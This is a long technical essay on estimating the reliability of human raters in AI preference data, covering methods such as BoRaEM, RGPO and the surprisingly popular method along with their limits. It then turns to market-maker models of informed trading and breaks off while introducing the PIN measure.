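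Shejole and colleagues prove that, under conditions far from those in practice, step 3 ends close to its best possible solution. The rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, where even an ideal rater picks the better item at most 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must also grow in proportion to the number of raters times the number of items. For the larger of their two real datasets, that product is 37 million, but the dataset has about 250,000 comparisons. The evidence for BoRaEM is therefore its performance in tests.

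### Results with real and simulated raters

The larger dataset, FaceAge, contains 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 raters said which of two faces looked older. In the smaller one, 624 raters made 11,763 comparisons of the difficulty of reading passages. Both have known answers, and accuracy here is the share of item pairs that the final scores order correctly.

| Method | FaceAge | Reading difficulty |
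|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Boltzmann form, fitted by gradient descent | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, estimating 4,091 reliabilities raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed known-answer questions with large age gaps, so probably few bad raters were left. On reading difficulty, the gain was about 1.5 points for BoRaEM and 2 for Crowd-BT. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over other ways of estimating reliability was speed. It took about 7 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 83 for gradient descent on the same model and 138 for Crowd-BT.

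The differences grew when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the real raters. Some spammers chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some inverted their answers. Spammers made up as many as 44.4% of all raters. BoRaEM and the other methods that estimate a β for each rater held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley-Terry deteriorated substantially. A developer who screens raters before hiring them will therefore probably see gains closer to those in the table, while one who buys labels from an open marketplace may gain much more.

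Estimating reliability can also make results worse when each rater supplies few labels. In a simulation with 500 raters, 100 items and no inverters, plain Bradley-Terry beat the methods that estimate reliability when comparisons were scarce. The smallest dataset had 2,000 comparisons, or four per rater.

In another simulation, Shejole and colleagues drew each β at random between −1 and 1. Plain Bradley-Terry did badly no matter how many comparisons it had, while BoRaEM did well. But informed raters and inverters are equally common in such a crowd, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which of two opposite rankings is right. BoRaEM's high scores here are therefore a poor guide to what a developer could achieve with only labels.

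### Reliability estimates in language-model training

BoRaEM and Crowd-BT learn a separate score for each item. That works for FaceAge, where each photograph appears in about 55 comparisons. But a language model's responses usually appear in only a few comparisons each, and the developer needs scores for responses nobody has rated yet.

One solution is to estimate reliability first and then train the language model on the cleaned labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RGPO, which uses the Dawid-Skene model with three possible labels (first response better, second response better, or tie). RGPO gives each pair of responses its most probable label and discards pairs labeled as ties. A rater's reliability score is the average of the diagonal of their confusion matrix, so a rater who guesses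 would score about 0.33.

RGPO also gives each remaining pair a weight in DPO training. It adds up the votes for each response, counting each rater in proportion to their reliability, and calculates the entropy H of the split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. The weight is

½(tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

where λ is a setting that controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51. The weight can't fall below 0.5 for any λ, so even the most contested pair counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

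Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how often it beat an older GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for response length. The win rate was 35.6% with ordinary DPO and 38.3% with RGPO. RGPO without its weights reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from the new labels. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the Llama model's score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

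Part of the gain may come from training on fewer contested pairs. Ties made up 12% of MultiPref under a simple vote and 29% under RGPO. To check this, Huang and colleagues removed the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence and trained with ordinary DPO, which gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 36.1%, well below RGPO's. A stronger check would have removed the same number of pairs, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

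Most MultiPref raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Those below 0.4 had mostly labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would often dismiss newcomers. Huang and colleagues also ran RGPO on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so they treated the first label on every pair as one rater's work, the second as another's, and so on. RGPO still improved most results, but these gains can't be credited to knowing which people were informed.

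### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a rater

RGPO still needs several labels per pair. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* by learning each rater's β, which they call trust, together with a neural network that calculates the rewards. The raters compare clips of simulated robots moving. Each rater can judge a different set of clips because all the raters' comparisons train the same network.

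After each batch of labels, the method compares each label with the network's prediction and adjusts the rater's trust by the size of the error times the reward difference. Trust rises for raters who agree with the network's current ranking, moves towards negative values for those who consistently contradict it, and moves towards zero for those who guess. The method then divides every trust value by the largest absolute value to fix the scale. When it updates the network, it gives extra weight to raters whose trust is far from zero, whether positive or negative.

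This process judges raters against the network's current ranking, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start all rewards at zero and all trust values at the same positive number. The first update then weights all raters equally and moves the network in the majority's direction. They tested the effect in 200 simulated runs per condition and counted how often the final ranking pointed in the right direction.

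| Simulated raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 informed, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 informed, 1 inverting | 100% | 36% |
| 1 informed, 3 inverting | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting at zero makes the method follow the majority, even when the majority is wrong. With three inverters and one informed rater, it inverts the informed rater's answers in every run. In simulations of every possible mixture of ten raters, it found the right direction about 99% of the time when informed raters outnumbered inverters. Ordinary network starting values would usually be safe too, since the success rate stayed at 92% or higher until the initial reward differences became unusually large.

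When most raters are reliable, inverting the labels of a rater who is consistently wrong can be very useful. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to sweep an object into a target, using three informed raters and one inverter. Their method succeeded about 85% of the time. The best competing method, which filters out suspicious individual labels, had roughly half that success rate, and a method that weights all raters equally stayed near zero. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, training with two informed raters, two guessers and one inverter produced an average reward of 533. Replacing the inverter with a third guesser reduced it to 263, because a consistent inverter's labels carry information, unlike a guesser's.

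These simulated raters all followed the formula the method assumes, the Boltzmann form, with β fixed at 1, 0 or −1. Real raters are unlikely to be so consistent. When the simulated inverter reversed answers only half the time, its trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the method gave its answers little or no weight. A rater who misreports on only a few topics to steer the model would probably keep a high trust value.

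### Reliability that varies by subject

Like η in the coin-flip model, a single β can't describe the nurse who judges drug doses well and code badly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on the pair as well as the rater. They simulated four raters on two robot-control tasks. Each rater's β was high within a specialty and declined towards zero outside it. They compared sending each pair to a random rater with sending it to the rater who had the highest β for that pair.

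Asking the best-qualified rater increased the average final reward from 396 to 756 on a balancing task and from 259 to 890 on a walking task. Each average covers only five runs, and the balancing results varied so much that the size of that gain is uncertain. The experiment gave the selection method each rater's true β for every pair, so it measures how much knowing the raters' specialties would help but doesn't show that a developer could learn them.

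Some pairs fell outside every rater's specialty because the two clips came from different parts of the task. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried choosing pairs of similar clips to avoid this. This raised the reward to 950 on the walking task but lowered it to 580 on the balancing task, possibly because comparing very similar clips gives the reward model little information. Language-model prompts can cause the same difficulty when they combine subjects. A request for a program that calculates drug doses needs a rater who knows both medicine and code, or two raters who each judge one part.

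A developer can estimate raters' specialties from labels by giving each rater a separate β for each type of prompt, or by predicting β from facts about the rater, such as their background. Liu and colleagues describe recent work on both. With separate values, there are soon too few labels to estimate each β. FaceAge has about 61 labels per rater, so dividing the prompts into ten subjects would leave about six for each β. Predicting β from a rater's profession needs fewer labels because raters in the same profession share an estimate, but it misses expertise outside that profession, such as a nurse's skill at coding.

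### Choosing which rater to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a developer who knows every rater's β can often learn more by asking someone other than the rater with the highest β, because how often a rater errs reveals how large a reward difference is. A rater who never errs always chooses the better of two responses, whether it is slightly better or far better, while a less accurate rater chooses the worse one more often when the two are close.

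The size of the difference matters because later training balances the reward against the penalty for drift. If the reward model overestimates a trivial improvement, training will change the language model too much to obtain it.

Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown number, makes the trade-off exact. If the true reward difference is d, one label from a rater with a known β carries information

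β² p(1 − p), where p = σ(βd)

A label's information about the reward difference d is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater gets the pair right. A higher β increases β² but pushes p towards 1, which shrinks p(1 − p). For d = 1, the information is 0.20 when β is 1, 0.42 when β is 2, 0.28 when β is 4, and 0.005 when β is 10. Estimating d to within a standard error of 0.1 would take about 240 labels from the rater with a β of 2, and about 22,000 from the rater with a β of 10. The information peaks when βd is about 2.4, so the best rater for measuring a difference gets that pair right about 92% of the time.

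The best rater to ask also changes as the developer learns. Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 raters with β values from 0 to 4 and used them to learn a person's taste in restaurants. At each step they asked the rater whose answer should most reduce the expected error. This worked better than always asking the most accurate rater, asking one at random, or always asking a rater with a β of 1. They asked accurate raters first, to learn which restaurants were better, and less accurate ones later, to learn by how much.

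This advantage depends on two assumptions. The developer must know each β in advance, because otherwise a high error rate could mean either a small reward difference or a poor rater. The mistakes must also follow the Boltzmann form. A rater who clicks without reading errs as often on clear pairs as on close ones, so the developer cannot infer the size of the reward difference from those errors.

When the reliabilities are unknown, the developer has to learn about the raters and the responses at the same time. Asking about a pair whose order is already settled tests the rater, while asking about an uncertain pair improves the ranking if the rater is good. Too many tests waste money on settled pairs, and too few let bad raters decide the uncertain ones. Chen and colleagues balance the two kinds of question by choosing the pair and the rater together. In experiments on real data, their method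 reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the total labelling cost.

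## When agreement is a poor guide to knowledge

Estimating raters' reliability from their labels works when informed raters agree with one another more than other raters do. It fails when raters share a mistake, when only a minority knows the answer, and when raters disagree about something that has no correct answer. Developers can't see any of these problems in an agreement rate, so they need some idea of when agreement tracks accuracy.

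### Where agreement does track accuracy

*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog et al., 2019) used four datasets with known answers to test whether people who agree more with their colleagues are also more accurate.

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
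| Finding skin cancer in images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting world events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Choosing the larger of two cities | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to pick out a group that did clearly better than average. Measuring one rater's accuracy precisely takes hundreds of labels, but ranking people is easier, and here each decision could be compared with those of dozens of colleagues.

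If N people judge the same cases and err independently, the expected gap between the average agreement rates of persons j and i is

(p_j − p_i) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1)

where p̄ is the average accuracy of everyone else. In a large pool with an average accuracy of 70%, someone who is ten points more accurate than a colleague agrees with the others about four points more often. When the average is 55%, the gap shrinks to one point. Below 50% it changes sign, and the best people agree least.

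The correlation also disappeared on the cases that most people got wrong, so agreement identified people who were good at ordinary cases but not those who could solve the deceptive ones. Kurvers and colleagues add that the relationship may not hold if errors are more strongly correlated within some groups than others. They saw no sign of this in their data, but raters who copy from one source are such a group.

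### Raters who copy one source

Suppose each item has two possible answers and an informed rater is right 90% of the time. Two other raters copy all their answers from the same website or language model, which is right 70% of the time. The informed rater agrees with each copier on 66% of items. The copiers agree with each other on 100% of items, whereas independent raters of the same accuracy would agree on 58%.

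Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.32, 0.32 and 1. The three-rater calculation then gives

informed rater: b² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1 = 0.1024, so b = 0.32 and the estimated accuracy is 66%

each copier: b² = 0.32 × 1 / 0.32 = 1, so b = 1 and the estimated accuracy is 100%

A vote weighted by these estimates always follows the copiers and is right 70% of the time. Following the informed rater instead would make it right 90% of the time. A plain majority vote is also right 70% of the time, but it doesn't produce estimates that would lead the developer to dismiss the best rater.

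Most developers would be suspicious of perfect agreement, but much less copying is enough to distort the ranking. If the two raters copy on a share c of items and judge the rest independently with the same accuracy, the product for the pair is 0.16 + 0.84c. When c exceeds 19%, the calculation ranks both of them above the informed rater, even though they agree on only about two thirds of items.

A fourth rater can reveal the problem. Suppose this rater works independently and is right 80% of the time. The informed rater's estimated accuracy is then 90%, which is correct, when it is calculated from a trio with the fourth rater and one copier, but still 66% when calculated from the trio with both copiers. This mismatch shows that some raters share errors, but not which ones. The labels would look the same if the two supposed copiers were always right, and the informed rater and the fourth rater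 were right only 66% and 62% of the time and tended to make the same mistakes. More labels from the same four people can't show which explanation is right.

A developer can identify the informed rater by using correct answers from outside the group. The informed rater disagrees with the copiers on 34% of items and is right on 79% of those. If an expert checks eleven of the disputed items, the informed rater has about a 99% chance of being right on most of them. The developer can also use known answers to distinguish copiers from accurate raters who agree because they are both right. Two independent raters who are each wrong 30% of the time are both wrong on 9% of items, while two copiers with the same error rate are both wrong on 30%. The developer can then count the copiers as a single rater.

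This remedy works only if the expert's errors are independent of the copiers'. An expert who consults the same website will confirm its mistakes. Raters can also share errors without copying, because they learned from the same training slides or believe the same popular myth. In that case, there may be no small group to merge.

### When only a minority knows the answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg.

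Respondents also predicted how others would vote. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" received more votes than the average prediction. Prelec and colleagues call such an answer surprisingly popular, and their method selects it even when it loses the vote.

To see why this works, suppose people know how the crowd would vote if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania and how it would vote if it were not, but don't know which is true. Everyone's prediction of the vote then lies between those two percentages. An answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is not, so the correct answer's actual share exceeds the predictions.

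Weighting votes by confidence cannot replace the predictions. The table shows a worked model from the same paper. In it, ideal reasoners answer the Philadelphia question and a similar one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
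| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

When two questions draw identical votes and confidence levels but have different correct answers, no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that following the more confident of two people usually helped, but when most participants were wrong, it produced worse decisions than the better of the two made alone. Confidence tracked how widely people shared an answer, whether or not it was correct.

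Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The general-knowledge study was the only one to recruit people from Mechanical Turk, and the average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of its questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. People who find prediction hard tend to answer "about half", which brings the method's answer closer to the majority's.

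The art study shows how a majority vote can overrule informed individuals. For a $100,000 artwork, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted that shared assumption once per person. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

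For preference labels, a developer could ask raters which response is better and what percentage of other raters will choose each one. Suppose one of two medical answers is fluent but contains a dangerous error. A nurse who notices the error would pick the plainer answer and predict that most raters will miss it. If 30% of raters choose the plainer answer and the average prediction was 15%, the method selects that answer because it is more popular than raters expected. The developer could then credit raters for choosing "surprisingly popular" answers, so that disagreeing with the majority doesn't lower the nurse's reliability score.

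Several limits make this more suitable for selected items than for a whole dataset:

- Its guarantee applies to large crowds, and most preference pairs have only a few labels. Even with 30 respondents on each of 50 questions, only 40% of simulated studies showed a statistically significant advantage over majority vote.
- Respondents must answer honestly, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out. A rater who wants a response to win can predict that hardly anyone will choose it.
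- Rankings need far more predictions. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes that a direct extension asks for a probability for every possible order, which for five responses means 120 probabilities.
- It helps only if the crowd is biased in a way that some members can foresee. *Beyond Majority Voting* proves that for language models that do no worse than chance and err independently, the method gives the correct answer no larger an expected lead than majority vote does.

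### When most raters are unreliable or hostile

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies how well a developer can find the best items in a large collection when only a fraction α of raters is reliable. The other raters may collude, with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The developer can personally rate a few of the items.

The method depends on reliable raters ranking items in roughly the same order. If 20% of raters are reliable, they form a cluster, and there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The developer compares their own ratings with each large cluster's favourites and keeps the cluster that matches best. Two raters in a large workforce rarely judge the same items, so the algorithm first has to estimate the missing ratings. It looks for a complete table of ratings that has few distinct patterns and fits the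 known ratings. It also limits how many items each rater can count as good, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top marks to half the collection.

The developer's own ratings are essential when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Hostile raters could copy the reliable raters' behaviour, except that they shuffle which items receive which ratings. The two groups would then look equally consistent, and the developer would need outside judgments to tell which one was honest.

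Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the work required of each person doesn't grow with the size of the workforce. If β is the share of items the developer wants to keep and ε is the acceptable loss in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of ratings needed per rater grows with

1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

and the number needed from the developer grows with 1/(βε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. With β = 0.1, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and with the unknown constants set to 1, these formulas give 12.5 million ratings per rater and 1,000 from the developer. The developer's figure is close to the theoretical minimum, but the raters' figure is probably far above what is necessary. The theorem therefore shows that recovery is possible in principle and offers little guidance on a budget. It also requires the reliable raters to make independent errors, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that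 the reliable raters share.

Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, show that without any known answers, even a workforce full of informed people can mislead the developer. They consider raters who want to appear informed and who all know some shared "prejudice", an answer that most people would give but that carries no information about the truth. In translation, for example, people often assume that a foreign word means what it sounds like, so an English speaker may translate the Spanish "embarazada" ("pregnant") as "embarrassed". A bilingual rater who expects others to do this may give the same wrong answer to avoid looking unreliable.

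Della Penna and Reid's impossibility proof compares two situations. In one, every rater is informed and reports the truth. In the other, every rater reports the prejudice, and the prejudiced answers follow the same distribution as the true answers did. The developer sees the same labels both times, so any method that approves the raters in the first situation must also approve them in the second. The proof applies to every method that relies on informed raters agreeing while uninformed ones guess at random. It shows that a bad outcome can be stable, but not that it is common, and Della Penna and Reid ran no experiments to measure how often raters settle on one.

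In the model, a small set of known answers prevents the bad outcome. The developer tests some raters against these answers, then uses those who pass to test others who labelled the same items, and so on through the workforce. Knowing the prejudice would also help, because the developer could look for people who follow it. In practice, the known answers must include items on which the prejudice is wrong. For example, everyone would pass a vocabulary test made up only of words that mean what they sound like.

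### Disagreement that is not error

All these remedies assume that a correct answer exists. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the shorter of two responses and 40% the longer. Two raters then agree on every item if they share a preference and on none if they don't. The agreement formula gives the majority an accuracy of 100% and the minority 0%. A method that inverts unreliable raters' labels would then count the minority's labels as votes for shorter responses. The surprisingly popular method could make the opposite mistake, declaring the longer responses correct if raters expected only 20% of others to prefer them.

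To decide what disagreement means, a developer has to know why it is asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

- Raters can extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider. The developer is free to overrule them, because the aim is to reproduce its wishes.
- Raters can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what some community believes or values. Ignoring good evidence would be irrational even when the developer disagrees with it.
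- Raters can hold authority, as a representative sample of the people a decision affects. Their choice then counts because of who they are, and the developer has a reason to follow it even if nothing shows that it is correct.

The roles call for different ways of choosing raters, interpreting disagreement and combining labels. The examples in this table are Coyne's.

| Role | Example | Whom to recruit | What disagreement suggests | How to combine labels |
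|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | People who judge as the developer would | Someone has misread the developer's wishes | One verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether a stated drug dose is correct | People with relevant expertise | Someone is mistaken | One verdict |
| Evidence about a community | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | The community is divided | The percentage on each side |
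| Authority | Whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election | A representative sample | People want different things | A voting rule that people can accept as fair |

Scoring raters by agreement suits extension and evidence about facts, but it is unsuitable in the other two cases, where it can remove the people whose views the developer set out to collect.

Developers have differed on whether to select raters for agreement. Coyne reports that for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. OpenAI could therefore have rejected an independent-minded rater whom Anthropic would have kept. Instructions seldom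 tell raters whether to predict what the company wants or give their own view, so two raters may disagree because they are answering different questions.

### Answers without a real opinion

Some disagreement comes from people who have no opinion to report. Survey researchers call their answers non-attitudes, an idea that Ghafouri and colleagues trace to Philip Converse's 1964 work. Converse found that many people gave close to random answers when they were asked the same political questions months apart.

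Raters in preference datasets also give inconsistent scores. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. The sample is small and the classification depends on judgment, but the two groups need different treatment because a constructed preference carries some information about what the rater cares about and a non-attitude carries none.

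Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It also made the panel stricter, because the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

The measure of inconsistency behind this result can misclassify careful raters as inconsistent. For each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the spread of scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread across random sets of the same rater's prompts. Someone who separates mild privacy violations from severe ones can look inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy prompt a 90 looks consistent. Some verdicts also change whichever half of the raters is kept. In simulations with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts flipped when the panel came only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when it came only from the less consistent half. Ghafouri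 and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. If the raters are meant to represent the public, filtering also changes whose views decide what counts as harmful.

An "unsure" button lets raters say they have no opinion. Frequent use of it can reveal unclear questions, although some raters may press it to avoid hard ones. Developers can also ask the same question twice to check for consistency, but a rater who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will pass this test while measuring something the developer didn't intend. Narrower questions, such as whether an answer is accurate or complete, make this kind of misreading less likely.

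### Changes in a rater's state during work

A rater's judgments may also shift with fatigue or distress. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material, and nobody has yet shown that strain changes preference labels.

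If strain makes raters favor comforting responses, averaging more labels won't remove the effect. Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The overall preference for that response then rises by three percentage points. For two equally good responses, a shift from 50% to 53% gives the comforting one a reward advantage of about 0.12. In an idealized version of the later training, a reward advantage of Δr multiplies the odds of producing a response by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drift. If λ is 0.1, the odds of producing the comforting response more than triple.

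Shared working conditions also make a dataset less informative than it looks. For groups of n raters whose answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters (1,000 divided by 20.9). The 0.1 is an assumption, since researchers have not measured this correlation for preference raters. Agreement scores can't reveal the problem, because raters who shift together still agree.

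Timestamps offer a better check. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session, or after a run of distressing prompts, once the developer has accounted for changes in topic, instructions and model version. If no drift remains, their hypothesis loses support. If some remains, the developer can give each item to raters at different points in their shifts and at different vendors, so that one group's state affects each verdict less. Timestamps alone can't show whether distress, boredom or practice caused the change.

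### Deciding whether "informed" applies

Before estimating who is informed about an item, a developer can ask what evidence would show that a label is wrong. There are four main answers:

- **A fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion**, such as the safe dose of a drug. Some raters are better informed than others, and the developer should weight them by accuracy. If a popular misconception is likely, it needs known answers or predictions of other people's votes as well as agreement rates.
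- **The developer's own policy.** An informed rater is one who understands the policy, and the developer can settle any dispute by ruling on it.
- **A survey of some population.** A rater can be badly informed about what other people find offensive, but a sincere report of their own reaction isn't an error. The developer should weight raters so that the sample matches the population.
- **Nothing.** The item is then a matter of taste or of legitimate political choice, and "informed" doesn't apply. The developer can still exclude people who didn't read the responses, but has no grounds for giving less weight to those who disagree.

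Many items mix these categories. A reply to a frightened patient who has missed a dose makes a medical claim, which a nurse can judge better than most people, and has a tone, on which the patient's view matters at least as much as the nurse's. Coyne recommends collecting a separate label for each dimension and handling each according to its role. If the developer collects only one overall preference, the extra weight the nurse gets for knowing about doses also applies to the nurse's taste in tone.

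## How market makers infer information from orders

Market makers, also called dealers, trade with strangers, some of whom know more about an asset than they do. They have long had to judge from behaviour alone which of these traders are informed. Unlike most developers who collect preference labels, they can soon roughly check their judgments by watching where the price goes after each trade.

### Why dealers lose to informed traders

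A market maker posts a bid, the price at which it will buy an asset, and a slightly higher ask, the price at which it will sell. If one customer sells at the bid and another buys at the ask, the market maker keeps the difference, known as the spread. Many customers trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash for a house, and the market maker makes money from them on average.

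A customer who knows that a company will announce large profits tomorrow can buy at today's ask, and the dealer will have sold too cheaply. Informed customers like this one buy only when the ask is too low and sell only when the bid is too high, so the dealer loses on every trade with them. It can't turn them away because it doesn't know who they are. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* that the dealer therefore has to charge everyone a spread, even if it has no running costs and competition holds its expected profit at zero. Uninformed customers pay for the dealer's losses to informed ones through this spread.

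### The Glosten-Milgrom model

In a simple version of the model, an asset is equally likely to be worth $1 or $0. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one unit. The dealer knows that 20% of customers are informed, but not which ones. Informed customers buy if the value is $1 and sell if it is $0. The others buy or sell at random.

If the value is $1, the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the value is $0, only uninformed customers buy, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the value is $1, given that the customer buys, is

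0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

The dealer sets the ask at $0.60, the asset's average value when somebody wants to buy it, and the bid at $0.40, its average value when somebody wants to sell it.

At these prices the dealer breaks even. Out of 100 customers, 10 on average are informed buyers, and each costs the dealer $0.40, or $4 in total. Another 40 are uninformed buyers, who pay $0.60 for something worth $0.50 on average, so the dealer earns $0.10 from each, which also comes to $4.

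After one purchase, the dealer's estimate of the value rises from $0.50 to $0.60, the price it has just charged. The next ask is $0.69 and the next bid is $0.50. A second purchase raises the estimate to $0.69, while a sale would return it to $0.50. In general, if a share s of customers is informed, each purchase multiplies the odds that the value is $1 by

(1 + s) / (1 − s)

and each sale divides them by the same number. With s = 0.2 the multiplier is 1.5, so two purchases raise the odds from 1:1 to 2.25:1. In the coin-flip model of effort, a label from a rater who is careful on 20% of items moves the odds on a clear-cut item by the same factor.

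To become 99% sure that the value is $1, the dealer needs to see about 11 more purchases than sales, which takes about 57 trades on average. If half the customers were informed, the ask would start at $0.75 and the bid at $0.25, a much wider spread. But the dealer would reach the same confidence after about 8 trades. A larger share of informed customers therefore costs the dealer more per trade at first, but the dealer learns the value faster.

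In *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Roşu, 2022), these two effects cancel exactly in the long run. The asset's value keeps changing, so the dealer never finishes learning it. In a steady state, each order has to remove as much uncertainty as changes in the value add. How much the dealer learns from an order also determines the spread, so the spread is the same whether 1% or 50% of traders are informed. The share of informed traders does affect how uncertain the dealer remains about the value, but that is harder to observe than the spread.

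In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) simulated several competing dealers trained by reinforcement learning and varied how much of the trading was informed. Informed orders hurt dealers most when such orders were rare, because dealers took losses without learning much about the right price. Profits tended to rise as informed trading increased, though unevenly.

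In the worked example, uninformed customers trade however wide the spread is. If they can walk away, a wide spread drives some of them off, which leaves the dealer with a larger share of informed customers and forces it to widen the spread again. Glosten and Milgrom show that this can shut the market down. Once trading stops, the dealer learns nothing more from orders, so the market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom also point out that everyone could be better off if the dealer accepted losses on some trades to learn from them and recovered the money on others.

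### Kyle's model of price impact

Glosten and Milgrom's customers trade one unit at a time. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a single informed trader chooses how many shares to buy or sell, and uninformed traders' orders arrive at the same moment. The dealer sees only the total and sets one price for everybody:

price = previous estimate + λ × (net shares bought), where λ = σ_v / (2σ_u)

Here σ_v is the standard deviation of the share's value, given what the dealer knows, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the uninformed traders' net purchases. The price impact, λ (lambda), is how much each extra share bought raises the price. It increases with the dealer's uncertainty about the share's value and decreases when there is more uninformed trading, which makes informed trades harder to detect.

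Suppose σ_v is $4 and σ_u is 1,000 shares. Then λ is $0.002, and net purchases of 1,000 shares raise the price by $2. If the informed trader knows the share is worth $4 more than the dealer thinks, buying 2,000 shares would push the price up by $4 and leave no profit. Buying 500 would raise the price by only $1 and earn $1,500 on average. The best choice is 1,000 shares, which earns $2,000 on average and closes half the gap between the dealer's estimate and the true value. An order of that size is no larger than an ordinary day's imbalance among uninformed traders, so the dealer can't tell whether it came from an informed trader. If uninformed trading doubled, the informed trader could buy twice as much and make twice the profit.

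When there are many rounds of trading, the informed trader splits the purchase into small orders spread over the rounds, so each is hard to distinguish from uninformed trading. The price then approaches the true value gradually and reaches it only at the end.

### Estimating the informed share from orders

In both models, the dealer knows how much informed trading to expect, but researchers have to estimate it. The best-known estimate is the probability of informed trading (PIN), from a model that Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman (1996) applied to stocks with different trading volumes.

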